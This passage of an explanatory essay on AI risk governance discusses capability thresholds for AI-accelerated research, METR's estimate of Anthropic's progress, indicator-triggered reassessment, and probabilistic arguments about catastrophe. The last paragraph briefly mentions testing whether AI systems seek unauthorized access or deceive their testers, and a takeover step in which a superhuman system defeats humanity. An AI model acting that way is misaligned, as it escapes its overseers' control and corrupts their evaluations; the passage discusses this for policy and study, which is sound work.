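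Choosing a threshold in advance does not end the argument either. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached the threshold. METR then estimated that Anthropic's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra thought Anthropic had already reached the threshold. Because the best estimate is just below two and the interval extends well above it, a cautious company and a confident one could interpret the same figure differently. Anyone who sets a threshold should also say how sure they must be that a system has passed it.

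Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. They prefer that indicators, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research, prompt a reassessment. This approach leaves room for judgment when the facts are unexpected, but it also lets officials reassess and do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint, in which governments agree on responses beforehand, is better for dangers that leave little time to deliberate.

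A warning can also affect whether the disaster it predicts happens. If people take the warning seriously and prevent the disaster, it will look like a false alarm. Here too, it would help if forecasters gave separate probabilities for a world with compulsory safety tests and a world without them. Others could then check which condition held, though they could not observe what would have happened under the other.

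Partial indicators can provide evidence for the earlier steps of an argument about catastrophe, but not for the last one. Researchers can test whether AI systems speed up AI research, seek unauthorized access or deceive the people testing them. They cannot safely test whether a system far more capable than any person would defeat humanity. If data confirmed the first three steps of a five-step argument and the other two each had an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 64% chance. That figure would depend on judgement about the two untested steps.
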